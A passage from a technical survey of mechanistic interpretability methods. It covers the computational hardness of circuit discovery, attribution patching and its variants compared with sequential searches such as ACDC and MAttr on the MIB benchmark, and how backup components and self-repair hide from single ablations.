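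Sequence doesn't always help so much. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* also proved that AND/OR circuits with unlimited depth and unlimited inputs per gate need exponentially many experiments, even if the experimenter chooses each one after seeing the last. The reason is easier to see in a circuit built like a combination lock. Take 20 pairs of wires and a hidden AND gate that has one wire from each pair as an input. The experimenter doesn't know which wires these are, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities. To reach the output, the gate's signal has to pass through 20 stages, one for each pair, and a stage passes it on only when the two wires of its pair have different values. (If v is the signal and a and b are the pair, the stage computes ((v AND a) OR b) AND ((v AND b) OR a).)

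Setting both wires of a pair to 1 closes that pair's stage, so the experimenter can't use the natural method for finding an AND gate's inputs, which is to set every wire to 1 and then switch them to 0 one at a time. Every experiment that keeps all the stages open sets exactly one wire of each pair to 1, and the hidden gate then outputs 1 only if those 20 wires are its own inputs. A wrong guess eliminates only one possibility, so the experimenter might need 1,048,575 attempts, whatever order they choose.

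A sequential plan saves many experiments when each result shows how to make the next one informative. In the row of gates, identifying the last gate made the one before it visible. The lock allows no such partial progress. The difference between the two kinds of plan is smaller for several classes of network whose nodes are each 0 or 1. *Efficiently Learning the Topology and Behavior of a Networked Dynamical System* (Rosenkrantz et al., 2022) shows that a polynomial number of queries is enough for these networks, whether the experimenter submits the queries together or uses earlier answers to choose later ones.

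The kind of experiment can also matter more than the order. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues showed that opening one route at a time, called a test path, can badly understate an effect when gates behave randomly. In one family of circuits, the signal splits into two routes and recombines at every stage. With all routes free, changing the first wire has its full effect on the output, but a test path through ten stages shows only 1/1,024 of that effect. When wires can carry more than two values, every test path can show no effect even though the free circuit shows the full effect. Testing only single routes would then miss the effect in any order, while one extra experiment with all routes free would reveal it.

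### Searching a network that is already known

A neural network's weights are available, so every gate is known, but there are too many subsets of components to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard the search is when the algorithm is given the complete network. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component.

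In one problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied, an algorithm receives a network, an input and a number u, and must find a set of at most u neurons that produces the same output on its own. This problem is NP-complete, so nobody has a fast general method for solving it, and most researchers believe that none exists. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete, as is finding a small set to patch so that the output becomes that of another input. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks, and the approximation methods they considered can't guarantee an answer close to the smallest sufficient circuit. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

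This limit applies equally to fixed and sequential procedures. If the common belief is right, no procedure can find the smallest circuit in every network using a polynomial amount of computation, counting both the runs and the work of choosing and analysing them. Adolfi and colleagues make this point about ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve these problems in general, even though each of its tests depends on earlier ones.

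Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, reached a similar conclusion about animal brains. The paper considers an experimenter who knows how all the neurons connect, can silence or stimulate any of them, and can choose each experiment in light of the last one. Under the same assumption about hard problems, finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour would still take exponentially many experiments in the worst case. Far fewer experiments are feasible in practice. For most of the animals Ramaswamy considered, running one experiment per neuron would take longer than the animal's lifetime, even at one experiment per second.

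Some easier goals are feasible, and one can be reached by binary search, as in the comparison game. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. A researcher can find one by putting the components in any order and removing them cumulatively from the front. The network works with none removed and presumably fails with all removed, so at some step it must go from working to failing. Binary search finds such a step in eight checks for a network with 156 components, like GPT-2 small, whereas a list of experiments fixed in advance would need all 155 partial removals to be sure of finding it.

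The saving comes with a weak guarantee, since the resulting circuit may still contain a great many useless components. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out what more checks can buy:

| Procedure | Order of checks for 156 components | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 8 | A circuit with at least one essential component |
| One greedy pass | 156 | Usually a smaller circuit, but not always one where every component is essential |
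| Repeated greedy passes | 156² ≈ 24,000 | A circuit that breaks if any single component is removed |

Even the last guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where the correct output is x₂. The output is the exclusive-or of whichever components remain, so two identical components cancel out. One component carries x₂ and two others carry x₁. Those three form a working circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, so a greedy search that tests single removals stops there. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a working circuit with only one component.

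If adding components never makes a working circuit fail, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, then one greedy pass produces a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without making it fail. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't guarantee monotonicity, since some components work against others, as the negative name mover heads do on the IOI task. Hadad and colleagues get it by designing stricter tests, which check a circuit over continuous ranges of inputs and of replacement values.

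When monotonicity holds, the strongest search in the paper is also the most parallel. It removes every single component, then every pair, then every triple, up to a chosen size, and records which removals break the behaviour. Every working circuit must include at least one component from each of these "blocking sets". A solver then finds the smallest set of components that overlaps every recorded blocking set. The size of that set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest working circuit, and if the set is itself a working circuit, it is the smallest. The algorithm skips larger sets that contain a known blocking set, but it can run all the removals of a given size at once. In the paper's experiments on small image models, this method was the slowest but came closest to the smallest possible circuit. Binary search was the fastest and left the largest circuits.

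### What carries over to a transformer

The best-known saving from choosing experiments sequentially is on a path of variables, where it cuts the number of interventions from 512 to ten. Most of that saving disappears in a transformer, because the interventions on the path were needed to find the direction of each arrow, and a transformer's architecture already fixes which components can feed into which. Researchers want to know which of the possible connections matter for a behaviour and what they carry, and the path theorem doesn't establish how many experiments that takes.

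Reading internal values removes other gaps. The row of 20 gates required 524,288 fixed experiments because the experimenter saw only the final output. If the experimenter could read every wire, two fixed runs would be enough. The first would set the inputs of every second gate and read what those gates compute, and the second would do the same for the rest. The combination lock would take 20 runs. In each, the experimenter would set one wire of one pair to 0 and all the others to 1, then read the hidden gate directly. Researchers can read every activation in a model whose weights they have, so neither example is a good argument for sequential experiments on what a component computes from its inputs.

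But reading a component's activation doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on it. To find that out, researchers have to intervene and watch the output, much like the value-injection experimenter. Seeing only the output limits what they can learn from setting many components at once. Eberhardt and colleagues' method would need only eight experiments for 156 variables, but each experiment returns a response from every variable the experimenter left alone. Ablating half of a model's heads and measuring the logit difference returns one number for the whole group. Researchers can't expect to learn from eight such numbers which heads matter or how they combine.

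The positive results for circuit learning don't cover transformers well either. Most depend on gates with few inputs, and the one that allows any number of inputs covers only AND, OR and NOT gates in circuits of fixed depth. The Distinguishing Paths Algorithm also needs a circuit without shortcuts. In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer can receive input from 143 earlier components, and the residual stream gives each of them both a direct route to that head and many longer ones. Activations also take continuous values. Angluin and colleagues extended their results to continuous circuits whose gates respond smoothly, but the extension is approximate and requires that there be few shortcuts. Without that limit, they found evidence that learning is intractable even in shallow circuits once the wires can carry many values. Because a transformer's weights are known, these results don't prove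 that finding its circuits takes an intractable number of runs, but they also don't guarantee that working backwards from the output will take few runs.

Some questions about transformers resemble the comparison game. For example, a researcher might ask at which layer a piece of information moves from one token to another. If the move happens only once, binary search over GPT-2 small's 12 layers takes about four patches, while a full sweep takes 12. Binary search therefore needs about a third as many runs, but with so few layers that saves only about eight, and the sweep would also show whether the information moved twice or only partly.

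Fewer runs may not take less time. A computer that can process 1,023 patched runs together will finish the fixed list from the comparison game in the time of one run, while the ten sequential questions take as long as ten runs. Choosing experiments one at a time becomes more valuable when each check takes a long time. For example, on one set of images, a greedy search using Hadad and colleagues' strict tests took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for a search that only checked sampled inputs.

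The computational hardness results apply more directly because they already assume a known network. Adolfi and colleagues note that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so their results are relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons. But these are worst-case results, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Such a structure could help a fixed set of experiments as much as a sequential search.

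In a transformer, choosing experiments in sequence could avoid an unmanageable number of runs mainly when a component affects the answer only under particular settings of several other components, and earlier results help find those settings. Backup heads meet the first condition, but the number of interventions needed to find them has to be calculated separately. How often trained models contain such arrangements has to be measured, because it can't be derived from worst-case theorems.

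## How well do fixed scores for single components locate a circuit?

Most methods for finding circuits score every component or connection and keep the ones that score highest. If scores from a fixed set of experiments locate circuits as well as a search that uses earlier results to choose later experiments, then locating circuits doesn't require sequential experiments. Researchers have compared the two approaches since 2023, and which one performs better has depended on how they measured success.

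### One gradient instead of thousands of runs

Exact patching, which runs the model once per component, is the simplest fixed set of experiments. In GPT-2 small, noising takes 156 runs per pair of prompts to test the components and about 32,000 to test the connections.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every activation at once. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays constant all the way from the clean value to the counterfactual one:

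estimated effect = (counterfactual activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

Activations are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product. Computing all the scores takes two forward runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass.

Suppose a network's score is 3a + b², where a and b are the outputs of components A and B. Both outputs are 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, so the clean score is 10. At the clean values, the score's gradient is 3 with respect to a and 2b = 4 with respect to b.

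| Component | Attribution patching | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0 − 2) × 3 = −6 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| B | (0 − 2) × 4 = −8 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

The estimate is correct for A, whose effect is linear, but double the true value for B. As a result, the two components are ranked in the wrong order.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same formula to connections and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every connection, then keeps the k with the largest absolute scores.

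A refinement, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

estimated effect = (counterfactual activation − clean activation) × average gradient over m points

In the example, B's gradient is 4 at the clean value, 2 halfway and 0 at the counterfactual value. The average is 2, which gives the correct effect of −4. One version of EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input vectors, and another blends activations. Either way, the researcher chooses the points in advance, so the method is still a fixed battery, though it needs m times as many backward passes.

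### Methods that react to their own results

ACDC and MechRL, Khadka's trained system, both cut connections step by step, so they are rule-driven sequences.

Mask-learning methods adjust a whole selection of components at once by giving each one a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the component's own output, 0 substitutes the counterfactual output, and 0.5 mixes them equally. After each run, a backward pass computes how to change all the mask values to better preserve the behaviour, and the method takes a small step in that direction. Edge pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) does this for connections. It adds noise that pushes the values towards 0 or 1 and a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a chosen size, so each new size needs new training.

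*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its method, MAttr, draws a random circuit size k at every step and shifts all the scores by the same amount until the mask values add up to k. It therefore learns a single ranking, from which a researcher can extract a circuit of any size. The standard settings use 500 steps for components and 5,000 for connections, and each step depends on the ones before it.

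None of these methods requires a person to interpret results between steps. People still choose the prompts, the metric and settings such as ACDC's threshold, but they can do so before the first run.

### From ACDC to a shared benchmark

On the task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC left out most of them.

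Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP on that task, on IOI, and on a small model's completion of Python documentation. They treated the published circuits as correct and measured how well each method separated connections inside the circuit from those outside it. EAP did better on two of the three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third.

EAP outperformed ACDC even though its estimates were poor. On the Python task, they correlated only weakly with the results of exact patching (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that they were about twice as large as they should have been. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important connections end up near the top. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, so the sequential search still helped.

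These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest. They covered small models, and the circuits used as answer keys came from people who had reported gaps in them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a standard benchmark of four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions) and four main models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

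For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plots their faithfulness against their size. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark summarises the curve in two ways:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a circuit can exceed 1 by performing the task more strongly than the model does.
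- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that the circuits match the model at every size.

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based scores and mask learning did best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, then reported an open competition on the benchmark. Exact patching of every connection is so expensive that their results include it for only three combinations of model and task. These are the CPR scores:

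| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| EAP-IG, then edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| All four scores averaged | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The last three rows all come from Mondorf and colleagues. Adding a sequential method to the fixed scores helped on two of the three combinations and made no difference on the third.

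The methods differ much less on CMD. On the same three combinations, EAP-IG scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04 for the average of all four scores. A random ranking scored 0.72 to 0.75. So a fixed set of gradients already comes close to the best result on these tasks if the aim is a circuit that behaves like the model. It does less well on the harder science questions with Llama 3.1, where EAP scored 0.18 and EAP-IG 0.22.

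Another entry, from Nikankin and colleagues, improved on EAP-IG by resampling the data and discarding connections whose scores switched between positive and negative from one sample of prompts to another. This did not require choosing new interventions. *RelP*, another fixed method, changes how gradients pass back through the network's nonlinear steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of the benchmark's five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

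Good behaviour doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections, so Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit. A score of 1 on this test means that every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it, and guessing would average 0.5. Arad and colleagues list 0.81 for the best version of EAP-IG. Plain EAP scored 0.73, and the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs scored 0.71. Fixed scores find much of a known circuit, but they also rank some connections outside it above connections in it.

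### What the 2026 methods added

MAttr, a sequential method, took first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard in 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 for connections, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, CPR is higher for circuits that outperform the full model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, MAttr's CPR was 10.59 on the validation set, so on average its circuits favoured the right name about ten times as strongly as the full model did. A circuit can achieve this by keeping components that favour the right name and leaving out those that work against it, such as the negative name movers, but it then gives a poor account of what the intact model does.

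Arora and colleagues recognised this problem and added a measure called compactness. It counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes in a way that gives small circuits more weight. These are average validation scores for whole components:

| Method | Design | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, denoising | Fixed | 63,000–144,000 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
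| Exact patching, noising | Fixed | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | Fixed | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | Fixed | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| MAttr with learning switched off | Fixed | 500 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | Sequential | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The last two rows come closest to a controlled test of whether sequential updates help. Both use 500 examples and one backward pass per example, but only full MAttr learns by updating its scores as it goes. Learning raised CPR by more than half and barely changed compactness. With learning off, MAttr scores almost the same as integrated gradients, which fits the paper's proof that MAttr's first update is, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients.

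For connections, the sequential method had no advantage in compactness. EAP-IG averaged 0.93, standard MAttr 0.83 and edge pruning 0.56. Versions of MAttr trained more on small circuits reached 0.92 to 0.94, about the same as EAP-IG, with a much higher CPR. So MAttr's learning clearly helps find the strongest possible circuit, but not a small one that still gets the answer right.

Khadka's results favour sequential search more clearly. Khadka compared ACDC, EAP-IG and MechRL on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Here faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's whole output distribution matches the model's. Five of the behaviours show the range:

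| Behaviour | ACDC: connections (runs) | EAP-IG: connections | MechRL: connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 |
| Completing acronyms | 103 (3,401) | 100 | 445 |
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached | 3,000 | Not reached |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on eight of the ten behaviours. Some of its leads over EAP-IG are too small to matter, because the EAP-IG sizes are all round numbers of at least 100. But on IOI and the syllogisms, EAP-IG needed many times as many connections as ACDC. ACDC had one advantage because it chooses which connections to cut using the same measure of distance between output distributions that Khadka used to judge the circuits. Giving EAP-IG that measure changed which behaviours it failed on, but it still failed on some.

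MechRL used about 2,500 runs per behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but training it took about 600,000 runs. It starts from the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest and prunes them. On every behaviour, 30 to 50% of the connections it kept would not be in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size. Deleting these connections reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, so the model was using connections that the fixed scores had undervalued.

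### Why a greedy search can lose to a fixed score

Because ACDC's cuts are permanent, their order can determine what it finds. Suppose a behaviour needs either of two inputs, A or B, and both are active. If ACDC tests A first, removing it changes nothing because B still works, so ACDC cuts A. The behaviour then depends on B alone, so B stays. Testing B first would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this structure, and ACDC recovered only one of the two inputs.

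A fixed score for single components can do even worse. Exact noising gives both A and B a score of zero, and so does attribution patching when the gradient at the clean activations is zero. In Conmy and colleagues' test, a gradient score equivalent to attribution patching recovered neither component.

Integrated gradients can find both A and B if they weaken together along the path between the prompts. If the score is a + b, capped at 1, and both outputs fall from 1 to 0, then both gradients are 0 for the first half of the path, where the sum is above the cap, and 1 for the second half. Each component's gradient averages 0.5, and multiplying that by the output's change of −1 gives a score of −0.5. This may help explain why integrated gradients beat exact noising in Arora and colleagues' comparison, even though exact patching has no approximation error. In the same comparison, denoising, which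 misses components that work only in combination, produced a ranking hardly better than random.

ACDC's threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total. With a threshold of 0.01, a thousand cuts that each add 0.009 would all pass and together add 9. With a high threshold, ACDC can also remove components that work against the behaviour. On IOI, it recovered the negative name movers only at a very low threshold, where it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. EAP ranks connections by absolute score, so a strong negative effect counts as much as an equally strong positive one.

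ACDC is also sensitive to the choice of metric. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the published circuit's connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 when it compared whole output distributions but only 0.59 when it used the logit difference. The gradient score reached 0.84 with the logit difference. In an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference, that difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run, so a connection's result depended heavily on when it was tested. EAP avoids this because it measures every connection against the same intact model.

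### Where the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching treats the network as a straight line between the clean and counterfactual activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the resulting error. For a component whose activation changes by δ, they split it into two parts:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the example with 3a + b², B has δ = −2 and H = 2, so the first part is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Adding this 4 to the estimate of −8 gives the exact effect, −4.

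Zhang and Wang found that the error in the estimate comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the component itself, such as the curved function that an MLP neuron applies to its input. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network differed from the neuron's own curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it worse.

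They therefore propose a reliability score, which is the size of the first error term divided by the size of the original estimate. It is 0 for A and 4/8 = 0.5 for B. A score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. Their workflow screens every component with attribution patching, flags those with high scores and corrects only those. The basic correction does not require this sequence, because calculating the reliability score already produces the term it needs. A researcher could correct every component in one fixed sweep with the same amount of computation. Screening first saves computation only with a computationally heavier version of the correction, which divides the patch into several steps. With five steps, it reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1.

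Some failures are better fixed by changing the metric or method than by adding a correction. If the metric is the distance from the model's own output, it reaches its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero, whatever its effect. The errors also vary across the network. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with MAttr about MLP layers but largely agreed with it about attention heads.

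Better estimates of single effects still leave out interactions. When a researcher patches two components at once, the error has an extra term for the pair. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components. Backup components create such interactions in trained models.

### What a list of parts leaves out

All of these methods return a list or ranking of components and connections, but the researcher still has to work out what each one does. In a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she", Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to find a route from the name, through the word "is", to the answer. They then had to check where the heads on that route attended and run more patching experiments to learn how the information moved.

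A ranking can also show that tasks share a component without showing why. On Llama 3.1, MAttr ranked the same two heads, 15.13 and 16.21, highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months. The ranking would look the same whether these heads perform one operation that all three tasks need or just move numbers from one token to another.

A single entry in a circuit can even represent a component that has two functions. In the small model that completes Python documentation, researchers had found by hand that head 1.4 does different things at different positions in the text. Conmy and colleagues also found this head using ACDC, but they had not split the network by position, so their circuit lists it only once.

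## Which components show their effect only after others have been removed?

Take an invented network with three parts: a primary P, a backup B and an irrelevant part N. Each part outputs 1 when it is working and 0 when a researcher removes it. The network's score is

score = P + (1 − P) × B

While P works, the second term is zero, so B has no influence on the score. Once P is removed, B supplies the whole score. N isn't in the formula.

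| Parts removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| N | 1 |
| P | 1 |
| P and N | 1 |
| P and B | 0 |

Removing either B or N alone doesn't change the score. A gradient doesn't separate them either, because the rate at which the score changes with B is 1 − P, which is zero. Their effects on the score differ only after P is removed. Removing P alone has no effect either, since B replaces it, but a researcher can recognise P in an ordinary run because its output goes straight into the score. The network is a simplified version of one in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

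Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so stopping Suzy wouldn't have saved it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, it is a case of overdetermination. Mueller argues that preemption is easier to deal with, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and check whether others then matter. With overdetermination there is no obvious place to start, and the researcher may have to search over sets of components. Backups in language models are examples of preemption. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so ablating one alone still has some effect.

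### Self-repair in trained models

Wang and colleagues found backups in GPT-2 small when they removed its three name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also damage later layers that use its output. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more, and late MLP layers,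 which normally lower it, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

McGrath and colleagues set out to automate ablation with an algorithm like ACDC. Self-repair makes this harder because a search that ranks components by total effect will undervalue any component that others can replace. But the repair is usually incomplete, so the search can usually still detect some of the component's effect.

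*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the removal of single heads on ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many later heads across several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

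Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from a backup. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Even a head with no later components can therefore show self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects, and they think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

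Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it is already present in the intact model. Instead of simply removing a component, they vary the strength of the intervention. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, a dose of −1 gives it the value from the counterfactual prompt, and 0 is halfway between. They then measure how much a later unit, such as a neuron, contributes to the right answer at each dose. The results roughly follow a straight line:

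contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, on true statements in a true-or-false task, the baseline is −0.33 and the slope is −0.73. The neuron's contribution to the right answer is −1.06 in the intact model (a dose of 1), −0.33 at a dose of 0, and +0.40 at a dose of −1. All three values equal the baseline plus the slope times the dose, but a researcher who compared only the first and last might conclude that the neuron had switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it.

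Across four models, 68 of the 81 units that the intervention could reach had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, the researchers varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had by far the steepest slope. A slightly curved line predicted the held-out doses better than a straight one, but the data still suggest a gradual response rather than one that switches on when the primary component fails.

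Gong and colleagues saw the same gradual response when they reduced the output of all three name movers together. At reductions of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the average effect of removing one of the eight documented backups was 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Real backups therefore have a small effect in the intact model, unlike B, which has none, so it may be possible to detect them there.

### What noising leaves out

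Denoising reveals B's effect but noising does not, as with any pair of components where either one alone is enough to produce the behavior. If P and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, putting B's clean value into the counterfactual run raises the score from 0 to 1.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two kinds of patching differ. They call the denoising result the pure indirect effect, meaning the effect that passes through the component alone. Noising measures this effect plus an interaction term:

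noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction takes four runs to compute. Write Y for the model's score, such as the logit difference:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the component's counterfactual value) − Y(counterfactual, with the component's clean value) + Y(counterfactual)

For B this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the denoising effect of 1 and leaves a noising effect of 0.

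The interaction is zero if either the component's output or the rest of the residual stream is the same on both prompts, or if the later layers only add the two contributions together. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much the component's output changes, how much the rest of the stream changes, and how strongly the later layers curve, as measured by their second derivative. Zhang and Wang's correction for attribution patching uses the same kind of second derivative, but it accounts for the component's own change rather than its combination with the change in the rest of the stream.

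Small differences between prompts therefore produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with three different names.

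Choosing similar prompts doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide components. With swapped names, all four induction heads would fall outside the top 26 under noising. Those heads help detect a repeated name, and both prompts contain one.

Some common test models hardly show the problem. Tracr is a tool that converts a hand-written program into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. A circuit-finding method can do well on these models without having to handle backup components.

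On IOI with three-name counterfactuals, the rankings differ in a way that matters for finding backups:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) | −0.44 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
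| 10.2 | Backup | 0.13 (11) | 0.05 (29) | −0.07 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 (142) | −0.36 (141) | 0.00 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |

Noising makes name mover 9.6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model. Denoising ranks the three name movers highest but misses most of the earlier heads that supply them with information. A researcher needs to use both methods, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

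Even both together don't identify the backups. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative interaction, as B does, but its noising effect barely changes when Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablate the name movers. The same is true of two other heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups. Head 11.2 has an interaction of about zero, but its effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24 when the name movers are ablated, the largest change of the eight. The four-run interaction measures how a head depends on everything else that differs between the prompts. Measuring how it depends on the name movers in particular requires ablating the head and the name movers together.

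Joint ablations can reveal large interactions between groups of components. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit has been ablated, ablating them raises it by about 1.1, because they then shift the logits towards the wrong name.

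Self-repair also appears outside attention heads. On the year-comparison task, ablating one early MLP layer lowers the score by 0.37, and ablating the next lowers it by 0.52. Ablating both lowers it by 1.11, more than the 0.89 total of the separate drops, so each layer partly compensates when the other is removed.

### Sweeping again after a removal

Gong and colleagues turned the follow-up experiment into a general procedure called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and treats all other heads as candidates. The procedure is:

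1. Remove each candidate alone from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still gone, remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the invented network, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when P is gone, so it scores 1. N scores 0.

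The procedure measures a change in output as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A shift that is the same for every token doesn't count, because it wouldn't affect the probabilities. The measure can be computed without knowing which answer is right.

Two propositions support the method. By Proposition 1, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. In that case, any score computed from those three measurements is the same for both components. The proof is by construction, using a network like the one with P, B and N.

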